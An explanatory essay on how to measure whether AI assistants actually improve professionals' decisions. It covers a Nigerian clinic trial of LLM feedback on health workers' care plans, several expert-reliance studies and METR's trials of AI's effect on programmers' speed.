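# Measuring whether AI assistants improve expert decisions

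## What it means for an assistant to improve a decision

A decision aid is any tool that gives a professional a score, an alert, a recommendation or written advice while leaving the decision to the professional. Judges consult risk scores before they set bail, hospital software warns doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, and many professionals now put their questions to AI assistants. Users often report that these tools help. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 test of an AI assistant at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading comments from a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The health workers reported that the model helped them give better care in 95% of visits. Physicians who examined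 the same patients and rated both versions of the plan, without being told which was which, saw little or no improvement.

Both groups may well have answered honestly. The health workers gave a practitioner impression, which covers anything users report about an aid, such as their satisfaction, trust, confidence or estimate of its benefit. The physicians were judging something closer to decision quality, which is how well decisions fit the facts of the cases, weighted by how serious each kind of error is. An assistant improves decisions only if decision quality rises, and much of the evidence people offer for improvement is about something else.

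### Liking an aid, following it, and deciding better

Trust is the easiest thing to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of following advice or deciding against it. Neither shows whether people followed the advice in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They found only 22 experiments that measured it objectively, and 20 of those tested novices, so this literature provides little evidence about doctors and judges.

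Developers tend to report how accurate the aid is on its own. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a risk score may predict well without outperforming judges, and may outperform judges without improving their decisions when they receive it as advice. An assistant can also make the work look better, for example by making a medical note longer and tidier. A reviewer who sees only the note will tend to approve but, as Abaluck and colleagues observe, cannot account for anything the clinician missed or left out of the record.

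An accurate aid can leave decisions unchanged. In a hypothetical example, a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, and an aid gives a recommendation on each.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right on her own** | 60 | 10 |
| **Doctor wrong on her own** | 20 | 10 |

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, and an AI aid working alone gets 80 right. They disagree in 30 cases. If the doctor ignores the aid, she stays at 70. If she switches to its answer in 10 cases where it is right and in all 10 where it is wrong, she gains 10 and loses 10. She still gets 70 right, even though her answers now match the aid's in 90 cases. If she had switched only in the 20 cases where the aid was right and she was wrong, she would have reached 90.

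There is another way to gain nothing. Replace the aid with one that is right in the same 70 cases as the doctor and wrong in the same 30. It is as accurate as she is, and it never gives her a reason to change her mind. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put this point in mathematical form. They define the value *v* of a piece of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could obtain by using it perfectly. If *H* is what the human knows and *A* is the AI's advice, the aid's potential contribution is

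*v*(*A* given *H*) = *v*(*A* and *H* together) − *v*(*H*).

The benefit users get is this quantity minus whatever they lose by using the advice badly. For example, they may count the same evidence twice, as when a physician reads a blood test and then treats the AI's advice as an independent second opinion, although the AI based it on the same test. In the model, this error can make decisions worse with an informative aid than without one. This is a theoretical result, and how often it happens in clinics has to be measured.

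Experiments with experts show that AI assistance can correct some decisions and spoil others. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its cited sources and let them revise. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Their ability to spot bad advice depended heavily on whether the citations seemed to support it. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

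An assistant can reduce experts' average error and still lead them to spoil more decisions than they correct. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once unaided and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. Their average error fell from roughly 14 percentage points to 12, and their confidence rose. But a sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the practical question is whether the estimate reaches that threshold. The experts changed their answer to that question to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting 29 wrong answers and making 38 right answers wrong.

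### Two kinds of error

Most professional decisions are choices about whether to intervene. Scoring them requires knowing the baseline outcome, which is what would happen to the person affected if the decision-maker did not intervene. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) base their method for evaluating decision aids on this idea in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In their example, a judge can release an arrested person on a promise to return or require a cash deposit. The baseline outcome is what the person would do if released without cash bail.

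| | No harm would follow without intervention | Harm would follow without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-maker does not intervene** | True negative: released, and commits no new crime | False negative: released, and commits a new crime |
| **Decision-maker intervenes** | False positive: cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime | True positive: cash bail for someone who would have committed one |

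A decision's ground truth is the fact that would show whether the decision was right. Evaluators seldom have it in full, so they use a reference standard instead, such as a laboratory test or a panel of experts. Bail decisions are even harder to evaluate because the decision itself determines which outcomes evaluators can observe, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

It is tempting to add up the two correct cells and call the total accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a simple reason for caution: if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no reoffence" is more than 95% accurate and quite useless. The errors need separate counts, and then weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the cost of a false negative at 1 and let *c* stand for the cost of a false positive relative to it:

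average loss = share of false negatives + *c* × share of false positives.

Suppose that among 1,000 arrested people a judge working alone makes 100 false negatives and 150 false positives, and that with a risk score the judge makes 80 and 190. Using the score prevents 20 crimes but adds 40 unnecessary bail orders. If both errors are equally bad (*c* = 1), the total loss rises from 250 to 270, so the score makes decisions worse. If an unnecessary bail order is a quarter as bad as a missed crime (*c* = 0.25), the loss falls from 137.5 to 127.5, so the score makes them better. The break-even point is *c* = 0.5. Data can't determine the right value of *c*, because it expresses how much a society minds burdening harmless people compared with failing to stop harmful ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about the threshold at which a score labels someone "high risk". Lowering the threshold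 identifies more of the people who will reoffend but also produces more false positives, and deciding where to set it is a normative choice.

The table classifies decisions only by what would happen without intervention, a limitation that Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore counts treatment as the correct decision even for a patient who is certain to deteriorate with or without it.

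### The comparison nobody can observe

An assistant improves a decision if the decision is better than the one the same person would have made on the same case without the assistant. Nobody can observe both decisions under identical conditions, but an evaluation can compare up to three ways of deciding: human-alone, human-with-AI and AI-alone.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians working alone, physicians who saw suggestions from the model GPT-5, and GPT-5 alone on written cases of kidney disease. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of responses from unassisted physicians, 57.5% from assisted physicians, and 77.1% from GPT-5. Physicians corrected 85 of the 178 answers in which they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The assisted physicians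 did far better than the unassisted ones but far worse than the AI, so whether this counts as a success depends on the comparison. An analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), it found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which is compatible with the AI having helped the humans.

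The kidney trial also shows why before-and-after figures can mislead. Physicians in the AI group recorded an answer before they saw the suggestion, and only 25.4% of those first answers were correct. Their accuracy rose by 32 percentage points after they saw the suggestion, but it was only 20 points higher than that of the separate group that worked without AI. They may have tried less hard on their first answers because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed somewhat by chance. A study with only the AI group would have suggested a 32-point benefit. The tissue-image experiment has a related weakness because the round with AI always came second, and some experts would have crossed the 25% threshold on a second look without AI.

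A randomized trial supplies the missing comparison by assigning the aid to cases or professionals at random. Across many cases, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so a later difference between them is due to either the aid or chance. To keep this advantage, researchers compare the groups as originally assigned, whether or not people used the aid, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. If a hospital gives an assistant to half its doctors and a third of those never open it, that third still belong in the assisted group. Comparing users with non-users would mean comparing enthusiasts with sceptics, who may have made different decisions even without the aid.

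When no one has run a trial, researchers look for a natural experiment, such as a rule change, a cut-off or a chance assignment that they did not arrange. A court may start using a risk score on a fixed date, or an alert may fire for patients just above a certain laboratory value but not for those just below it. These studies, also called quasi-experimental, observe real decisions on a large scale. Unlike trials, they rely on the assumption that nothing else relevant changed on that date or at that cut-off.

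Even a perfect trial leaves some uncertainty, because a different sample would have given a slightly different answer. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. The procedure behind a 95% interval would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. Loosely, the interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes two examples. In one trial, Goh and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for diagnostic cases, and those physicians scored 2 percentage points higher than the others, with an interval from −4 to 8. It is more accurate to call this result undecided than to call it "no effect", as people often do, because the data fit both a moderate benefit and a modest harm. In the other trial, 92 physicians answered questions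 about managing patients, and the gain was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gain, since the interval excludes zero, but the true gain could be less than half of the 6.5 points measured.

Reassuring results need to be read with the same care. In the kidney trial, only 1 of 69 correct first answers (1.5%) became wrong after an incorrect AI suggestion, but the confidence interval extends to 7.9%. That interval accounts only for chance. It does not include the added uncertainty from testing on tidy written summaries with a single diagnosis, which real patients rarely resemble.

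### Process, outcome and luck

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Types of Health Care Quality Measures* sorts measures of care into three types: structure (what staff and equipment a provider has), process and outcome. A process measure captures how professionals did the work, such as how good their notes were or whether they followed guidelines. An outcome measure captures what happened afterwards to the person the decision was about. One process measure in the National Quality Forum's US training handout *Types of Performance Measures* (2015) is the share of stroke patients who receive clot-busting drugs in time. Whether those patients survive and can walk again is an outcome.

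Process measures are popular because they are available at once and for every case, whereas deaths and new crimes may be rare, take months to appear, and depend on much besides the decision. But using process measures to judge decisions assumes that a better process leads to better outcomes. Faster clot-busting treatment is a useful measure because other research links it to recovery. Most of the changes an AI assistant makes to a note have no comparable research behind them, so a better note is at most a reason to check whether treatment also improved.

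Outcomes can also mislead about the quality of a decision. Suppose a doctor examines a man with chest pain, correctly puts the chance of a heart attack at one in a thousand, and sends him home, where he has one that night. This counts as a false negative in the two-by-two table, but the decision was sound given what the doctor knew. If a judge releases a plainly dangerous man who happens to stay out of trouble, the decision counts as a true negative, although the judge was only lucky. Amin and colleagues therefore define decision quality by expected loss, which is the loss averaged over everything that might be true given the information at hand. Evaluators compare error rates over hundreds or thousands of cases for the same reason, since luck tends to even out between the groups. A good assistant can change which decision has the lowest expected loss by giving the expert better information.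 If an assistant had correctly put the risk for the man with chest pain at one in ten, sending him home would have been a poor decision even if he had stayed well.

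## Nigeria: the same care plans judged by four measures

Abaluck and colleagues ran their Nigerian trial at two private clinics in the city of Kano between January and May 2025. Community health extension workers, who train for three years and often serve as the main provider where physicians are scarce, used the AI assistant. The researchers judged the workers' care plans in four ways: the workers' own assessments, assessments by physicians who had examined the same patients, laboratory tests, and, for a small group of patients, assessments by academic physicians who had only the written records. The workers' and academics' assessments each suggested that the assistant improved care, but the examining physicians' assessments and the laboratory tests give that conclusion little support.

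The trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), identifies the model as the September 2024 version of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model. An earlier abstract in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) gives "GPT4" instead. The registry entry is probably right, since it gives the exact version and states that the team used it in all cases. Both models are more than two years old, and a current one might give better advice.

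### One visit, step by step

1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, the tests to order and the drugs to prescribe. A prescription could depend on a result, such as a malaria drug only if the malaria test was positive.
2. The clinic's record system sent the plan to the model. The prompt asked for the brief, practical feedback a supervising physician would give, using only tests that the clinic could run.
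3. The worker read the feedback and could revise the plan. The researchers had trained the workers to treat the feedback as possibly wrong and to adopt only advice they agreed with.
4. An on-site physician examined the patient afresh, wrote an independent plan, ordered tests and treated the patient. The AI's feedback played no part in treatment.
5. Research staff asked about symptoms of malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, and offered tests that the physician had not already ordered. The laboratory ran these extra tests over the next day or two, so the results could not influence the physician's own choice of tests.
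6. The physician then reviewed all the results and rated the worker's two plans, which carried the labels A and B in random order. The physician rated A before seeing B and did not know which plan came after the AI's feedback.

The trial included 660 patients, but because of a software error, physicians always read the unassisted plan first until 25 February. Physicians found an error 2.7 percentage points more often in whichever plan they read first, so a fixed order would have favored the AI. The researchers discarded the early ratings, which left 491 patients for that part of the analysis, and kept all 660 for comparisons that needed no rating. Ratings exist for 450 of the 491. According to Abaluck's replication package (2025), the team lost some survey data in a server disruption in April and May.

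### Why compare two plans for the same patient?

In slides with the same title as the registry entry, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for not simply waiting to see who recovered. Nobody knows for certain what is wrong with most clinic patients, and the effect of one visit on a patient's health is almost always small. A trial of health outcomes would therefore need a great many patients. Comparing two plans for one patient avoids much of the problem, because an unusually difficult case counts against both plans equally. The researchers estimated

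*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cF* + *e*,

where *Y* is the rating of a plan and *a* is a separate constant for each patient. *T* is 1 for the assisted plan and 0 for the unassisted one, *F* is 1 for the plan the physician read first, and *e* is whatever remains unexplained. The effect of the AI's feedback is *b*, the average difference between the two plans after allowing for reading order.

Pairing made the estimates much more precise. A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the share of plans containing an error, the paired comparison had a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Abaluck and colleagues also made an unpaired comparison, using only the plan each physician read first, and its standard error was 4.5 points. The unpaired comparison would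 need about eight times as many patients to be equally precise.

Pairing shares the weaknesses of the tissue-image experiment and the kidney trial. The AI gets credit for correcting mistakes that a worker would have caught on a second look, and workers who expect feedback may take less care over the first draft. Both would make the AI look better than it is. Workers could also learn from the feedback and write better first drafts over the months, which would narrow the difference and bias the result the other way. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) included a check for this in the analysis plan they filed before the trial.

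### What the workers and the on-site physicians thought

The table sets the main results side by side, with standard errors in brackets.

| Who or what judged the plans | Evidence used | Unassisted plans | After AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own impression | No separate rating | "Better care" in 95% of visits |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Own examination and test results | 64% had an error | −0.9 points (1.6) |
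| On-site physicians, 59 selected patients | Own examination and test results | 93% had an error | −3.6 points (4.8) |
| Academic reviewers, same 59 patients | Written notes and test results | 63% had an error | −15.8 points (4.4) |
| Laboratory tests for three conditions | Test results and symptoms | 7.4% of treatment decisions were wrong | −0.4 points (0.4) |

In response to the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their test orders for 33%. When they left the study, all 19 who answered said they would like to use the model again, and 18 said it made them more confident in their decisions.

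The workers' reports of the AI's mistakes depended on how the researchers asked. When asked after individual visits, workers reported a medical error in the feedback for about 3 of 642 visits (0.5%). In the exit survey, 10 of 18 agreed that the model's responses had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that workers reported few errors during visits because each report required a written explanation.

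The on-site physicians counted any treatment that was not completely appropriate as an error, from missing advice to rest to entirely the wrong drugs. They found errors in 64% of unassisted plans, so there was a lot to improve, and the feedback lowered that share by 0.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. It rules out a large improvement by this measure, so this result is more informative than that of the GPT-4 trial of diagnostic cases, which was undecided. In plans made with the feedback, the physicians found slightly fewer missing drugs (down 2.5 points from 38%) and missing care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%), and no change in diagnoses. They also found more tests that were unlikely to be useful (up from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients).

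Counting errors gives a trivial one the same weight as a fatal one, so the physicians also estimated how much healthy time a patient would lose by following the worker's plan instead of the physician's. The researchers built a scale for this out of familiar mistakes. On this scale, an adult loses 20 minutes of healthy life from an unnecessary malaria drug for a viral infection of the nose or throat, 8 days from a failure to lower uric acid in gout, and 23 years from a failure to give the right antibiotics for septic shock. The physician decided which two mistakes an error fell between, then used a slider to place it between them.

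This measure is closer than an error count to decision quality as expected loss, but it's very hard to estimate precisely. The average loss fell by 147 hours per patient, but the standard error was 353 hours because a few ratings measured in years outweigh hundreds measured in minutes or days. The researchers had foreseen this and planned to rely on simpler comparisons. Physicians judged the two plans equally harmful in 51% of cases, and in the rest they favoured the assisted plan only slightly more often than the other. The share of plans in the most harmful category fell by about one percentage point, a borderline result. A sample of 450 patients is too small to establish whether that effect is real, but if it is, it could matter more than everything else in the table, because it would mean preventing about one severe error in every hundred visits.

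The blinding was imperfect. Physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also rated a plan more favourably when they thought the AI had influenced it, though some may have guessed "AI" because the plan looked better. Hostility to AI is therefore unlikely to explain the disappointing ratings, and adjusting for the physicians' guesses hardly changed the results.

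### What the laboratory tests showed

Laboratory test results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The next table shows how many patients would have had a test under each plan, excluding patients with no usable result. The researchers counted patients as free of a condition if their test was negative or if they had none of the relevant symptoms.

| | Unassisted plan | Assisted plan | On-site physician's plan |
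|---|---|---|---|
| **Malaria:** tests for the 15 patients who had it | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Tests for the 560 who did not | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| **Urinary infection:** tests for the 15 who had it | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tests for the 339 who did not | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| **Anaemia:** tests for the 49 who had it | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Tests for the 400 who did not | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The workers were ordering far too many malaria tests for the dry season, when the disease is rare, and the feedback led them to drop some. In the smaller sample after 25 February, testing fell by only 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4, so the evidence for a reduction is weaker than the full sample suggests. The assisted plans lost one malaria case because a worker misunderstood the AI's advice. The AI had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the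 drug.

For the other two conditions, the feedback led to more tests but found few extra patients. The workers ordered 27 extra anaemia tests and found one extra case, a yield of 3.7%, although 11% of the adults in the sample were anaemic. Testing adults at random would have found more cases on average, but with so few tests the difference could be due to chance. The 15 extra urine tests also found one infection. At 50 cents a test, that may be money well spent, so a rise in negative tests doesn't prove that decisions got worse. The larger problem is that even with the AI's feedback, nearly all the patients with anaemia or a urinary infection went untested.

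Treatment matters more than testing. The researchers used the test results to check whether each plan gave the right drug to patients who had one of the three conditions and withheld it from those who did not. Before the feedback, 7.4% of these decisions were wrong, and the small fall afterwards was well within what chance would produce.

The last column of the table shows that the physicians' judgement, as a reference standard, has faults too. The physicians ordered many fewer needless tests than the workers, but they would have tested only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia. These faults have a limited effect on their ratings of the workers' plans, because they had seen the results of the extra tests before they rated the plans.

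### Why the academic reviewers disagreed

The academic reviewers were three physicians in Kano with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. According to Abaluck's replication package, they did their reviews in September and October 2025, months after the visits. For each of 59 patients, two of them read the notes without knowing which plan was assisted. The share of plans in which they found an error was 15.8 percentage points lower for the assisted plans. The on-site physicians found a difference of only 3.6 points among the same patients.

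The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site physician had judged the unassisted plan very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The academics' 15.8 points therefore can't be applied to the clinics' patients in general, and the fair comparison is with the on-site physicians' ratings of the same 59. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 12-point gap between them has a standard error of about 6.5, so it is only just small enough to be explained by chance. The groups differed more clearly over which plan would do less harm. The academics favoured the assisted plan by 25 points, while the on-site physicians favoured the unassisted plan by 7. On whether a plan would cause short-term harm, the two groups agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

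Abaluck and colleagues read through the cases and traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI kept mentioning it, even though the prompt had called high blood pressure "a low priority" unless there were signs of severe heart disease. In a sample response that they reproduce, the patient has a joint problem in her leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The AI's first recommendation is to measure her blood pressure again and, if it stays high, to start or adjust treatment before giving her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure further. An academic reading the file would see a serious risk and a plan that now addresses it, but the physician who met her might think that the treatment would do nothing for her pain, or that she was unlikely to keep taking the pills.

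That explanation favours the on-site physicians, but the researchers offer another that favours the academics. The academics had more training and may have known more about the long-term effects of high blood pressure. If so, the AI did improve these plans, and the physicians overlooked the improvement because they were concentrating on the immediate complaint. According to Abaluck and colleagues in the World Bank's version of the paper, the gains that the academics saw were improvements in managing long-term risk. The trial can't show which group was right.

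A review of notes also can't detect what a worker missed or left out of the record. Some researchers get around this by sending actors to clinics as unannounced patients and comparing the visit with the record. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* cites work in which nearly a third of the recorded physical examination steps had not taken place. According to *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, scores from medical records in developing countries correlate poorly with results from such visits. However, *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda* refers to research in which record review gave broadly similar results to direct observation and re-examination of the patient by a trained clinician, although record review overestimated quality on some measures.

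Missing information can be only part of the explanation in Kano, because the academics had the on-site physician's notes and the test results, although they had not met the patient. Reading from a file also doesn't always make assisted plans look better. Abaluck and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5, rate the plans for harm. It predicted short-term harm from 96% of unassisted plans, compared with 52% for the physicians, and its ratings showed no clear benefit from the feedback either.

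### Which suggestions the workers followed

To see whether the workers picked out the AI's good advice, the researchers used GPT-5 to list every change the AI had suggested and label whether each would bring the plan closer to the on-site physician's. The AI suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. These labels are approximate, and the slides by Sautmann and colleagues give a preliminary count of only 2.8 suggestions per patient.

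The workers followed about a third of the suggestions. The researchers' counts make it possible to work out how often they followed each type:

| Suggestion about | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
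| **All suggestions** | **37%** | **34%** |

Overall, the workers were hardly better than chance at choosing which suggestions to follow. This total slightly understates their judgement, because more than a third of the helpful suggestions concerned the patient's history and examination, and workers seldom acted on suggestions of that kind. They showed some judgement about prescriptions and advice, and almost none about tests. Even for prescriptions, they made only about one more helpful change than unhelpful change for every ten patients. This is consistent with the direct comparison of the plans. Before the feedback, 66% of workers' plans lacked at least one drug that the physician prescribed, and the feedback lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points.

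The dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues were much better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. But they had more training than the health workers, and they were answering test questions with a single correct answer. In Kano, advice counted as good if it agreed with one physician, who could be mistaken. Some suggestions that GPT-5 labelled unhelpful, perhaps including some about blood pressure, may have been sound.

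Poor notes may also have contributed to the poor advice. To test this, the researchers replaced the worker's description of each patient with the physician's, kept the worker's diagnosis and plan, and asked the original model for feedback again. The model made about one more helpful suggestion about tests for every ten patients. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, so better notes would have solved only a small part of the problem.

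### Plans that nobody carried out

The health workers knew that their plans would not be carried out. No patient was pressing them for antibiotics, and they had no reason to sell extra drugs to raise money for the clinic. Both pressures lead to overtreatment in ordinary clinics, so the study had little chance of detecting whether an assistant helps workers resist them. According to Sautmann and colleagues, the workers were also better trained than most. Many of the cases were more difficult than they would usually handle, and in 77% of visits the worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician.

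In the World Bank version, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That conclusion is reasonable for the model and prompt they tested, but extending it to newer systems without another trial would be a mistake.

The researchers did not follow the patients' health either. For malaria, a test result is a fair substitute for follow-up, because it shows whether the patient needed the drug. But no test that week could show whether treating high blood pressure would prevent a stroke years later. The academics and the on-site physicians may have disagreed about benefits of this kind. Studies in Kenya, where clinicians treated patients with an AI assistant's help, could at least examine what happened to some of those patients afterwards.

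## Software developers and the reliability of users' own estimates

The health workers in Kano believed that the assistant had improved their care in 95% of visits, but the physicians who disagreed could have been wrong. Users' estimates are easier to check in software development, because researchers can time the work. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked experienced programmers how much time AI was saving them and timed their work. The programmers thought AI had cut their working time by a fifth, but it had increased it by almost as much.

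The trial shows that competent people can be badly wrong about a tool they have used for many hours. It measured time rather than decision quality and used tools from early 2025, so it can't show whether AI improves a doctor's diagnosis or whether today's tools slow programmers down.

### What the developers believed and what the clock showed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and well established, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and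 110 with it prohibited. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Some tasks are harder than others, so the researchers used each developer's forecast of the unaided time as a measure of difficulty. They estimated

log *T* = *a* + *b* × *AI* + *d* × log *F* + *u*,

where *T* is the time the task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the forecast time without AI, and *u* is whatever remains unexplained. The percentage change in time is exp(*b*) − 1, so a *b* of about 0.17 corresponds to 19% more time. Without this adjustment the difference would have been 34%, because the coin flips happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks.

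| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was available |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured time | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these figures mean that the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later thought they had needed 80, and actually needed 119.

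The slowdown is fairly uncertain, because the interval almost reaches zero and is somewhat wider under a method that also accounts for the choice of these particular 16 developers. The error in the developers' estimates is much better established, since the 20% saving they estimated lies far outside the interval.

These developers judged time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so the tasks they expected to be long usually were. The times they reported also agreed with their screen recordings. On the tasks that had both, the slowdown with AI was 24% by their own reports and 25% by the recordings. They misjudged only the difference AI made, even though their own reported times showed it. A doctor could likewise be an excellent judge of patients and still misjudge how much an AI assistant helps.

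In the recordings, developers with AI available spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown seemed to be worse on tasks they already knew well, where they had least to gain, although the trial was too small to show which explanations matter most. Work done with AI took longer but was not obviously different in quality, which the researchers judged only informally.

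### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many programmers had moved to AI agents that carry out whole tasks on their own. METR (2026) published the results in February, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because of a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed.

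Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours unaided, and that AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she leaves the five tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, it will show no saving. Randomization can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks she submits. The bias therefore probably makes AI look less useful than it is.

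Other problems may have biased the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest ones, the tasks they do finish make unaided work look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Task times also became harder to measure because developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

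METR thinks that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before. That is plausible, but the argument about withheld tasks assumes that developers know where AI helps them most, and the first trial gives reason to be cautious about their expectations. Developers could overestimate every saving and still rank their tasks correctly, but nobody has checked whether they do. A refusal to work without AI also reflects a developer's own impression of how much it helps, and here such refusals determined what the trial could measure. Shorter and better-paid experiments might reduce the problem.

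METR's next study relied only on self-reports. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. Seven people reported gains of at least ten times on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial or because their work suits AI less well.

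### Why impressions mislead

A developer who finishes a task with AI has to imagine how it would have gone without it, and the METR survey suggests that people don't have a consistent estimate. METR asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and also what fraction of its value would have remained. The two answers should be roughly reciprocal, but they disagreed noticeably.

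Users who can see both versions still need to learn which was better. The health workers in Kano could see their first plan when they revised it, but nobody told them which plan was better. Professionals often get such feedback late or never. A doctor may not hear that a patient she sent home went to a different hospital the next day. A judge may learn that someone he released committed a crime, but can't learn what someone he detained would have done. Years of experience with an assistant will not correct a user's wrong impression of it if the user never learns the outcomes that would show the mistake.

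Doctors had trouble judging their own performance before AI assistants existed. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with external assessments. Of 20 comparisons, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one. Judging an assistant's contribution is harder still, because users must assess their performance both with the assistant and without it.

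People may also mistake ease for quality. One developer in the first METR trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", another "didn't really think about some of the problems", and a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that a misjudgement about speed fully explains this, and they may be right. Less effort is a real benefit to a tired doctor, but it is not evidence that the diagnosis is correct. The pathology experts in the tissue-image experiment became more confident with AI even though they changed more decisions about the 25% threshold from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

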